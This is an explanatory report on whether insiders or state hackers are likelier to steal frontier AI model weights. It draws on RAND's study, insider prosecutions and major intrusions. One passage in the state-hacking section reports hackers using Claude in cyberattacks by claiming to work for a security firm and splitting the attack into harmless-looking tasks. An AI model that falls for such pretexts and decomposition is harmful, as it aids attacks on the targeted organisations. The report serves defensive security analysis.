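# Insiders or hackers: the likeliest route to theft of frontier AI model weights

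## What a theft of model weights requires, and what "likeliest" means

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's limits. Frontier labs, the companies that train models among the most capable in the world, generally keep the weights of their strongest models secret. An employee could copy the weights out, hackers could break in from outside, or the two could work together. People disagree about which route is likeliest, partly because they mean different things by "likeliest".

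### Why a copy is worth stealing

A copy of the weights saves the thief the cost of training. The American research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight security later work builds on, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation, which is now old, cost far less, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from the weights.

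The file is also useful at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a stolen training technique, which is useful only to a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has the file can also get around the lab's safeguards. A lab can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), exfiltration, the moving of copied data out of the organisation's control, lets an adversary remove those refusals by further training, misuse the model on a large scale, or use it for AI research.

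In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because the original maker has more hardware and lower costs. He guesses that selling the model to another government might bring $100 million or more, but much less if freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a couple of months. He sees more value in a model that the lab has not yet released, especially one that speeds up AI research. A thief who wants the model for a weapon is less affected by newer releases, because a dangerous capability stays dangerous after a better model comes out.

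### What any theft needs

Every theft of weights needs access to a copy, the ability to read it, a way to move it out, and enough time before someone discovers the operation. (Training an imitation on a model's answers avoids all of this, but it yields a different model and not the weights.)

Employees and hackers differ most in their access to the weights. Copies may be stored in training systems, in research environments, on servers that answer staff or the public, and sometimes on a customer's premises. Some employees have access to one of these places every working day, while a hacker has to gain it first. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, described a typical path in which malicious code runs on an employee's computer and the attacker moves from there to the company's servers, then to wherever the weights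 are.

Someone who reaches the weights file may still be unable to read it, because the lab may have encrypted it and stored the keys elsewhere. More important for the comparison with insiders, most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to its weights. RAND recommends that labs give staff a narrow software interface through which they can run and test a model but not copy it. A researcher limited to that interface cannot take the file, despite having legitimate access, and a hacker who hijacks the researcher's account must find a way around the same restriction.

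The thief then has to move the copy out, over a network or on a physical device. Frontier models take up terabytes, so transferring one is easier to notice or block than stealing a document.

An insider may need far less time than outside hackers. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service corrupted the updates of a widely used network-management program. Nevo estimated that they had undetected access to the victims for about 14 months. But an insider has colleagues, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that when an employee turns, some of the people nearby usually suspect it. Even discovery after the theft, which a state's hackers can often tolerate, would probably be unacceptable to an employee who lives near the office.

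Because a theft fails if any step fails, the chance of success is a product:

P(theft) = P(access) × P(read, given access) × P(move out, given both) × P(enough time, given all three)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacker's chances at the four steps are 20%, 25%, 40% and 50%. The hacker's overall chance of success is then 1%. An insider who is certain to have access, and whose chances at the other three steps are 40%, 50% and 50%, has an overall chance of 10%. Certain access accounts for a factor of five in this tenfold advantage, and better odds of reading the file and moving it out account for the remaining factor of two. A defence that halves the chance of moving the file out would halve both totals, while one that only makes it harder to break in from outside would lower only the hacker's.

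### Who counts as an insider

In this report, an insider is a person with authorised access who knowingly helps with a theft, whether or not they know who it is for. In a remote intrusion, hackers gain access from outside through software flaws, stolen credentials or deceived staff, without an insider's help. In a hybrid attack, hackers and an insider each carry out part of the theft.

Under these definitions, an insider doesn't have to be an employee of the lab. A contractor with a login who knowingly copies the weights is an insider, and Delaney and colleagues also count contractors. So is an engineer at the cloud company that rents the lab its machines, if the engineer's job includes rights over those machines, even though the lab may not know who the engineer is. RAND lists vendors with access to information under supply-chain attacks, so a tally built on its categories could count a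 theft by that engineer as a supply-chain attack instead.

An employee who is tricked into helping an attacker does not count as an insider. Nevo's example is a $180 USB cable with hidden electronics that let an attacker control the computer it is plugged into. An employee who picks one up in a hallway and plugs it in helps the attacker unknowingly, so the case counts as a remote intrusion. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a broader definition of insider risk, which covers harm that a person with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly". Under that definition, a great many phishing attacks involve an insider, and insiders account for a much larger share of all breaches. Anyone comparing statistics from different sources needs to check which definition each one uses.

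Using a hijacked account is also a remote intrusion, although in the lab's logs it may look exactly like the owner's work. Investigators who find a valid login still have to establish who used it.

An employee recruited under a false flag is harder to classify. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that competent recruiters rarely ask anyone to betray their values for money, and instead build a story around what the person already believes. They might say that a journalist wants to report honestly on what the model can do, that a group wants AI to be free for everyone, or that a leak would remove the profit motive and slow a dangerous race. The employee never learns that an intelligence service is behind the story, but is still an insider because they know they have no right to hand over the weights. An employee who copies the weights to a new server on a forged order from a manager thinks the copying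 is authorized, and so belongs with the people who were tricked.

Nevo also describes gradual recruitment, which falls between these cases. The recruiter first asks for small favours and later uses them for blackmail. Someone who has only given a friendly consultant an organisation chart has not knowingly helped a theft. If the consultant then threatens to expose them and they hand over a password, they have knowingly helped, though under duress. If hackers then use the password, the attack is a hybrid.

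Some reports, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* among them, now also call AI agents insiders, but the question here concerns people.

### Four readings of "likeliest"

The "likeliest" route could mean the one that attackers try most often, the one most likely to succeed on a given attempt, the one that costs least per success, or the one that accounts for the largest share of expected thefts. These can be different routes. The table continues the invented example and adds invented costs.

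| | Remote intrusion | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 5 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 10% |
| Cost per attempt | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per success | $10 million | $5 million |
| Expected thefts | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The expected number of thefts is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, and the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by that chance. Intrusion has more attempts and accounts for two-thirds of expected thefts, but insider attempts are more likely to succeed and cost less per success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 63% by intrusion (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 41% by insider (1 − 0.9⁵).

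These comparisons are sensitive to the assumed numbers. If there were ten insider attempts instead of five, the expected thefts would be equal. If an insider attempt cost more than $1 million, perhaps because recruiters approach many people before one agrees, intrusion would be the cheaper route. The number of attempts also depends on how they are counted, since a phishing message sent to a thousand firms and a year-long campaign against one lab could each count as a single attempt.

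Published expert judgements are mostly rough estimates of how likely a single attempt is to succeed. RAND asked specialists to score the feasibility of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5. Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with basic defences, and a method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. RAND adds that many attempts would raise the overall chance that one succeeds. A high score for bribery, for example, would therefore not show that bribery will cause the most thefts.

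An attacker choosing a route will consider the cost per successful theft and the risk of getting caught. A lab should care more about the expected number of thefts by each route, ideally weighted by how much harm each thief could do. This is the hardest sense of "likeliest" to estimate, because there are hardly any confirmed thefts to count.

### The answer depends on the attacker

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept unchanged in 2026. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

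| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
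| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND put insiders in OC3 with ten-person criminal teams because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping is a little odd, since a lone employee has nothing like the skills or money of such a team. Because it is based on the investment defence requires, we can infer little from it about which of the two is likelier to succeed.

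Criminal groups routinely break in from outside, but a group that stole weights would then need a buyer, and Banerjee's doubts about resale apply. A rival firm probably has no hacking unit, but it meets the lab's staff and can offer them jobs. It would also have to hide what it took, and Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspect service. A leading state could use any route. The OC4 and OC5 definitions include human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking, so a state's attack need not be remote.

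### The two positions

On one view, a rogue or recruited employee is the easiest route to the weights. Employees start inside the outer defences, and a good cover story makes them easier to recruit. The best-known calculation for this view comes from Nevo, who told Rodriguez and Harris that he doubts any head of a frontier lab has 50 employees whom they trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even if a lab had 50 such employees and gave them all full read access, the chance that none of them would leak the weights would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The specialists RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

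The 2% in that calculation is an assumption, though, and the result depends heavily on how many people have read access. With five such people, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%. People who agree that the risk is significant also don't necessarily agree that it is the largest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts ranked human intelligence as the top threat to research ideas, which a person can give away in conversation. A terabyte of model weights can't be passed on that way.

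The opposing view is that remote hacking by states is the most likely route. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and because they reuse tools and infrastructure, each additional attack costs them far less than the first. They also collect zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Nevo points to Chinese rules that require researchers to report flaws to the government, which he says passes them to its hackers, and he calls the software used for machine learning "shockingly insecure". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post, rates frontier companies' defences as roughly good enough against crime syndicates and insiders, but not against attackers with greater resources. If that is right, labs are least prepared for state hackers.

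This case also has weaknesses. A state with the capacity for a hundred operations a year has to spread them over every target it cares about, and AI labs are only a few of those. National security experts told RAND that most attacks by highly resourced states never become public, which is a good reason to distrust counts of known hacks. But Nevo says even less becomes public about human spying. The specialists he consulted on top-tier state hacking ranged from those who thought standard industry practice would stop it to those who thought nothing could. He rejects the first view based on the evidence and thinks the second is somewhat overstated.

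Both positions can be true at once, as in the invented table, where the insider is cheaper per theft but intrusion still produces more thefts. They conflict when used to predict which route a well-resourced state would try first against a particular lab. The state's choice depends on how many people at the lab can read the weights and how much data can leave before anyone notices.

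## How an insider could take the weights

An insider and a hacker both need access to the weights, a readable copy, a way to get that copy out and enough time. The insider starts with some of these, and how many depends on their job.

### Who has access, and to what

Almost everyone at a frontier lab has a badge, a work laptop and a login to the company's chat and documents. Most engineers can read at least some of the lab's code. Fewer can run unreleased models, often through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. Even fewer should be able to open the weights files. They might include the staff who maintain the training clusters and storage, researchers whose experiments alter the weights, and administrators who can grant that access to themselves or others.

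Access to the code around a model can be very broad. In a report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described a single shared repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone who could read it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. If that is right, an engineer there could learn a lot about the systems around a model without being able to open the weights file.

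### How an employee comes to act

Some insiders steal without being recruited, because they already want to found a company, impress a new employer or make a point about the technology. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, may have been one of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, and the first emails that prosecutors cite about a job at a Beijing start-up date from about 13 June. But those emails referred to an offer that the start-up's chief executive had already made. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the company was courting Ding when the thefts began, and it isn't clear whether he or the company approached the other first.

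In other cases somebody approaches the employee. The Seattle Times' *Seattle man accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* gives the FBI's account of how a Saudi official approached Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships at Twitter. The official met Abouammo in 2014 during a tour of the company's headquarters by Saudi entrepreneurs, and took his contact details. Later that year they met again in London, where Abouammo was at a conference, and the official gave him a watch worth more than $30,000. The FBI alleged that within a week Abouammo began looking up private data about users who interested the Saudi royal family. A court found him guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia in 2022, and Mint reports that he was sentenced to 42 months in prison.

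A recruiter can also use threats, or a state can train an agent to apply for the job. RAND considers training an agent more expensive, but points out that many employers filter candidates on similar criteria, so an agent trained for one sensitive employer needs little adjustment to suit another. An investor can also persuade the employer to enter a partnership that gives outsiders legitimate access.

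### Recruiting under a false flag

RAND argues that recruiting an employee is easier and less risky than it looks to people with no experience of espionage, because the recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they are or what they want the material for, and can choose a cover story that fits the employee's beliefs. People without that experience tend to imagine a foreign agent who asks an employee to betray the company. Many employees would refuse such a request out of loyalty, and any who reported it would expose the country behind it.

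More people will agree to a request that fits what they already want, and fewer will report it, because it doesn't look like espionage. Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time and stops when somebody agrees or somebody reports. If each employee agrees with probability *a* and reports with probability *r*, the chance that an agreement comes first is

*a* / (*a* + *r*)

In an example with invented numbers, 2% of employees accept an open approach and 20% report it, so a recruiter who approaches them one at a time has about a 9% chance of being accepted before being reported. If 5% accept a false-flag approach and 5% report it, the chance rises to 50%. Most of the improvement comes from the fall in reports. A report would also harm the recruiter less, because the employee could describe only the false identity.

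This reasoning is plausible, but public cases give it limited support. RAND's examples of bribery and cooperation include Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied for money. Montes's case is good evidence that recruiters use people's beliefs, but RAND does not describe her or Hanssen as deceived about whom they served. Ding and Abouammo do not seem to have been deceived about that either. The case for false flags is based mainly on what specialists say about methods that rarely become public.

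Model weights also suit the tactic unusually well in one way, because a person who believes that AI should be open to everyone has a reason to release them, while hardly anyone has an ideological reason to hand over the design of a network card. But someone who thinks they are freeing a model will expect to see it published. If it never appears, they may realise what happened and tell the lab's security team, so the recruiter may be able to use that story only once.

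Labs warn their staff about attempts to recruit them. According to Mint, OpenAI's training sessions include the story of a stranger who keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child and asks an employee, also there with a child, about work. Other scenarios involve money, eavesdropping in cafés and seduction, and staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. This training should make employees more likely to report an approach, but it probably helps less when the recruiter seems to be a campaigner whose views the employee shares.

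### What access spares the insider

A hacker who gets into a company has to work out where the valuable material is and how unfamiliar systems fit together, and each search risks setting off an alarm. An employee learns most of this at work and can ask about the rest.

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, shows how much an employee can find out, if the prosecutors' account is right. They accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, investigators say he used a workplace productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. They also link him to a chatbot account, associated with his wife, that someone used to ask how to build and conceal recorders.

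OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. Investigators think it had been there since about 28 September. Alfozan's job let him get as far as the conference-room door, but he was not authorised to go in. Surveillance footage allegedly shows him entering the room on 5 October and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

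CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that federal agents arrested the former OpenAI engineer on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In October prosecutors told the court he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. UA.News' *Прокурори США пов’язують ексспівробітника OpenAI з владою Саудівської Аравії* reported that prosecutors later alleged his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI during September, and that he had uploaded some files to Dropbox.

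Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. A judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Pernik disputed that he would flee, citing his US citizenship interview on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

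On 24 November a judge granted Alfozan bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). He pays half and three friends guarantee the rest (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). His lawyer looks forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

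### How the data leaves

Ding's case gives the fullest public account of the next step. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about them. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. According to the indictment, Ding copied material from company files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection.

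The uploads continued until 2 May 2023. In the indictment, prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the figure at trial at more than 500. The US Department of Justice put the theft at more than 2,000 pages. The material described Google's AI chips, the systems that connect thousands of them, and the software that assigns work to them.

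Meanwhile, Ding took part in fundraising for the Beijing start-up and then founded his own company in Shanghai, without telling Google about either. While he was in China in December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at his usual building on three days, so that Ding appeared to be at work.

Google first noticed an upload when he copied more files from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads. On 29 December it learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first. An insider may need little time to steal something, but his uploads went undetected for longer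 than the SolarWinds hackers, who went unnoticed for 14 months.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

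On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

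An employee leaving for a rival poses a similar problem. In 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. According to SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, the company accuses him of downloading proprietary material about its Grok models, leaving for a competitor and deleting logs to cover his tracks. These are xAI's claims in a civil suit, and the commentary does not include Li's response.

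McConnell (2026) reviewed the Ding verdict before the judge threw out the espionage counts, and concluded in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* that perimeter defences do little against someone who uses ordinary credentials and approved tools. That is fair for documents, but nobody could move a frontier model out through a notes application, and a cap on how much data can leave applies to employees as well as hackers.

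### Where the route fails

An attempt to recruit an insider can fail if the person refuses and reports it, or agrees but turns out to have access only through a restricted interface. In the second case, the insider would have to obtain wider rights, find a colleague who has them, or help hackers get in. Asking for wider rights leaves a record, and a colleague might report the approach. RAND therefore considers two measures critical to defending against insiders: reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights, and making interfaces hard to copy the weights through.

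Colleagues can't be relied on to report an insider. Nevo, who led the RAND study, expects that some of the people around a disloyal employee will suspect them. At least one of Ding's colleagues had an obvious reason for suspicion, because Ding had asked them to scan his badge while he was travelling. The colleague did so, and told Google only when investigators had the footage.

Logs are more reliable, but somebody has to read them in time. Investigators could reconstruct a year of Ding's uploads from Google's records, but by the time they looked, he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January. Agents arrested Alfozan three days before his flight. Ali Alzabarah, a second Twitter employee whom prosecutors accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before they could charge him. A lab that reviews its logs every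 quarter is therefore much better protected against an employee who plans to stay, and could be caught years later, than against one who is about to leave the country.

### The models that did leak

None of the cases so far involved a confirmed theft of weights. Two well-known leaks did involve weights, and RAND counts them as one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model being leaked irreversibly.

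In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Because so many outsiders had legitimate copies, the most likely source is someone whose application Meta had approved, although the public evidence does not prove it. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also leaked online, under another name. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, and said the file was a compressed copy of an older model.

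The Mistral leak came through authorised access, if Mensch is right, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. If so, and if the leakers knew they had no right to publish the weights, both were insiders in the sense used here, although neither would have worked for the developer. They would not have needed to breach a perimeter or get around a restricted interface, because the developer had supplied the files. The leaks are good evidence that weights leak quickly once many people hold usable copies, but much weaker evidence about a lab that keeps its best model on its own servers and lets a few dozen employees read the weights.

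### From documents to weights

The cases against employees accused of taking secrets from AI companies are not evidence that model weights are easy to take. Ding took technical documents, and none of the seven categories of trade secrets in his indictment covers weights. The case against Alfozan is about recorded conversations. Li's case is about Grok material that SC Media does not describe precisely, and xAI's claims remain allegations.

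Companies have to share documents with the many people who build things from them, but most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could open much of what he took, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose duties related to them. Both accounts are compatible with many people having access, and Ding's duties made him one of them.

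In terms of the four steps from the previous section, Ding's case is strong evidence that an insider can have access and enough time. It gives almost no information about the chance that one could read a protected weights file or move terabytes out unnoticed.

There is still some reason for concern, because a company that overlooked a year of uploads may have missed other things, and documents about infrastructure could help a later thief find the weights. The controls may have changed since. According to one source in the NDTV story, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. That suggests the company saw a need for improvement, but it doesn't show how well the weights are protected now.

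Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he said that AI labs vet their staff far less than defence contractors, which face strict background checks and limits on hiring foreign nationals. His time at both companies gives his view of their vetting some weight. But the 90% figure is his opinion. Weak vetting shows only that a spy could get in, and the article reports no particular person or incident.

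Even if he is right, a spy at the company may not be able to read the weights. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 50 can read the weights, and every employee is equally likely to be a spy. If there is a 90% chance that the company has at least one spy, each employee has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being one, and the chance that at least one of the 50 is a spy is only about 2%. These numbers are invented, and an intelligence service would try to get its agents into those 50 jobs or recruit the people who already hold them, so the real chance could be several times higher.

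## How state hackers break into technology firms and AI labs

Outside hackers start without an employee's login, badge or knowledge of the company, so they have to take over someone else's access and use it unnoticed. State hackers have done this at several large technology firms, and in some cases reached the firm's most closely guarded secrets. Outsiders have also got into OpenAI and Anthropic, although no public account shows any of them reaching model weights.

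### The steps of an intrusion

Hackers often start by breaking into something of little value, such as a public forum, an old test account or one employee's laptop. They may exploit a flaw in internet-facing software, send an employee a link to a malicious page, guess a weak password, or tamper with a product the target already uses. A large firm has thousands of accounts and programs that could let them in, including forgotten ones, and they need only one.

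Once inside, state hackers look for credentials. These include passwords and access tokens, which are strings of characters that services issue to keep a user logged in. Anyone who copies a token can act as that user until it expires or the service cancels it, usually without facing a second login check, because the real user has already passed it. A signing key is more powerful. A service uses it to mark tokens as genuine, so a thief with the key can make new tokens for other people's accounts.

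The first account the hackers take over rarely has access to what they want, so they use it to reach another with more access, and then another. Defenders call this lateral movement, and it is when the hackers' unfamiliarity with the network is most likely to give them away.

Hackers who plan a long stay create several ways back in, in case the firm closes one. They also hide their activity. The corrupted SolarWinds update did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, which made it harder to link the update to the malicious activity that followed. A long stay gives hackers time to learn who has access to what, and to wait for a model to finish training.

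State hackers typically collect the data on one machine, compress and encrypt it, and send it out in a way that resembles the firm's normal internet traffic. This works well for emails and code, but terabytes of weights are much harder to hide.

A break-in is therefore only part of what the four-step formula counts as access. In the earlier invented example, the hacker's 20% chance of access could be the product of an 80% chance of getting a foothold, a 50% chance of finding useful credentials, and a 50% chance of moving from there to the systems that hold the weights. Four in five attempts would then produce a break-in, but only one in five would reach the weights.

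### Five state campaigns

Governments or the companies involved have publicly described all five campaigns in the table. The campaigns are famous largely because they succeeded, so they don't show how often such attacks fail.

| Campaign | First entry | Time before discovery | What the hackers reached | Most guarded assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 (China) | Malicious web page using a zero-day in Internet Explorer | Not published | Google's intellectual property; limited data on two Gmail accounts | Reportedly yes: code of the password system |
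| SolarWinds, 2019–20 (Russia) | Corrupted software update | About 14 months | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | At some victims |
| Storm-0558, 2023 (China) | Unknown | About a month for the mailboxes, unknown for the key | Microsoft signing key; email of more than 500 people | Yes: the key |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–24 (Russia) | Guessed password on an old test account | About seven weeks | Microsoft leaders' email, later some source code | Some source code, but no sign of customer-facing systems |
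| Campaign using Claude, 2025 (China) | Not published for each victim | Not published | Passwords and private data at a few of about 30 targets | Not known |

In January 2010, Google disclosed Operation Aurora, an attack it said it had detected in mid-December. It said the hackers had stolen intellectual property, which it did not describe, and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The New York Times later reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, that the attack began when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message. From that computer the hackers reached those of software developers at the California headquarters, and within two days they had copied the code of the system that controlled passwords for Google's services. Developers need access to the code they work on, so the hackers only had to find the right developers. A lab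 whose researchers can open the weights from their ordinary computers would have the same weakness.

The SolarWinds hackers broke into their victims' networks through a software supplier. About 18,000 customers installed its corrupted update, and the hackers chose a small fraction of them to attack further. At Microsoft they viewed source code, downloaded small parts of it for some cloud and email products, and searched it for passwords and keys. Microsoft said it designs its products on the assumption that attackers can read the code. An AI lab can't protect its weights this way, because the weights themselves are what attackers want. The security company FireEye lost some of its most sensitive possessions, the tools it used to imitate attackers when testing its clients' defences. FireEye also exposed the campaign, after its staff asked an employee about a second phone on his account and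 learned that it wasn't his.

In 2023 a China-based hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to forge tokens for email accounts at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It also reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had suggested that the key was in a crash record that engineers moved to the office network, but later acknowledged that it had found no such record containing the key.

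This is probably the case that should worry an AI lab most. Microsoft meant to keep the key in a highly restricted system, and hackers got it by a route that the company's own investigators couldn't reconstruct. But a key takes up a couple of kilobytes, and a terabyte of weights is about 500 million times larger. The theft is good evidence that state hackers can reach and read a closely guarded secret, but it isn't evidence that they could move out something as large as a frontier model.

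Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the Russian foreign intelligence hackers whom investigators blame for the SolarWinds breach. In late November 2023 they broke into Microsoft by trying common passwords on many accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test system and had no second login check. An application on the test system still had extensive rights over Microsoft's office systems, and the hackers used it to read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024. A week later it said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached production systems, source code or AI systems. In March it reported that they had used secrets from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. It also said they had increased some of their attacks, including password guessing, as much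 as tenfold in February.

Microsoft's first statement may have been accurate at the time, but it was out of date within seven weeks. AI labs have made similar statements soon after intrusions into their own systems, and those could also go out of date.

The 2025 campaign is the least documented. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* relays Anthropic's account that a group, probably state-sponsored, used Claude against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told the chatbot that they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and said that a "small number" of the attacks succeeded.

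### What hackers gain over recruiters

The 2025 campaign shows that a failed hack does the attackers little harm, which is one advantage of hacking over recruiting insiders. A group that fails against most of its 30 targets can still keep whatever it took from the others. A recruiter who approached 30 people and won over a few would leave more than 20 others who might report the approach.

Hackers can also attack from their own country, where they are harder to arrest. American prosecutors have charged many Chinese and Russian state hackers, but few have appeared in an American court. Abouammo, the Twitter manager who spied for Saudi Arabia, was living in Seattle when the FBI arrested him. A government can also deny links to hackers known only by a name Microsoft gave them more easily than links to an agent on trial. China denied involvement in the Storm-0558 attack, and Russia denied involvement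 in the SolarWinds attack.

Hackers can also try again after they are discovered, which insiders usually can't do. Midnight Blizzard continued to attack Microsoft after the company found it and said so publicly. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that researchers had linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, which would mean that some of the same people had been attacking technology companies for more than a decade.

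Repeated attempts against the same lab help hackers less than the earlier 63% figure would imply, because that figure assumed a hundred independent attempts at 1% each, and these attempts are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lab has no usable path from its office systems to the weights, in which case every attempt fails, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but a hundred attempts would have only a 43% chance of at least one theft, and no number of attempts could raise that chance above 50%.

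Attacking many firms with the same tools also raises the risk of discovery, because one alert victim can warn the rest. If each of 100 victims independently has a 3% chance of noticing an intrusion, the chance that at least one notices is about 95%. FireEye's discovery ended the SolarWinds operation for every victim, and State Department analysts told Microsoft about the forged tokens. A state that badly wanted one lab's weights might therefore reserve its best tools for that lab, and give up some of the efficiency of reusing them.

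### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and read employees' conversations about unannounced products. According to Tweakers' *'OpenAI hield diefstal bedrijfsgeheimen verborgen'*, which relays The New York Times, the hacker did not reach the source code or databases of user data. OpenAI told its staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no data about users or partners. It suspected an individual rather than a state. Many companies refer such incidents for investigation of possible state involvement, but OpenAI did not.

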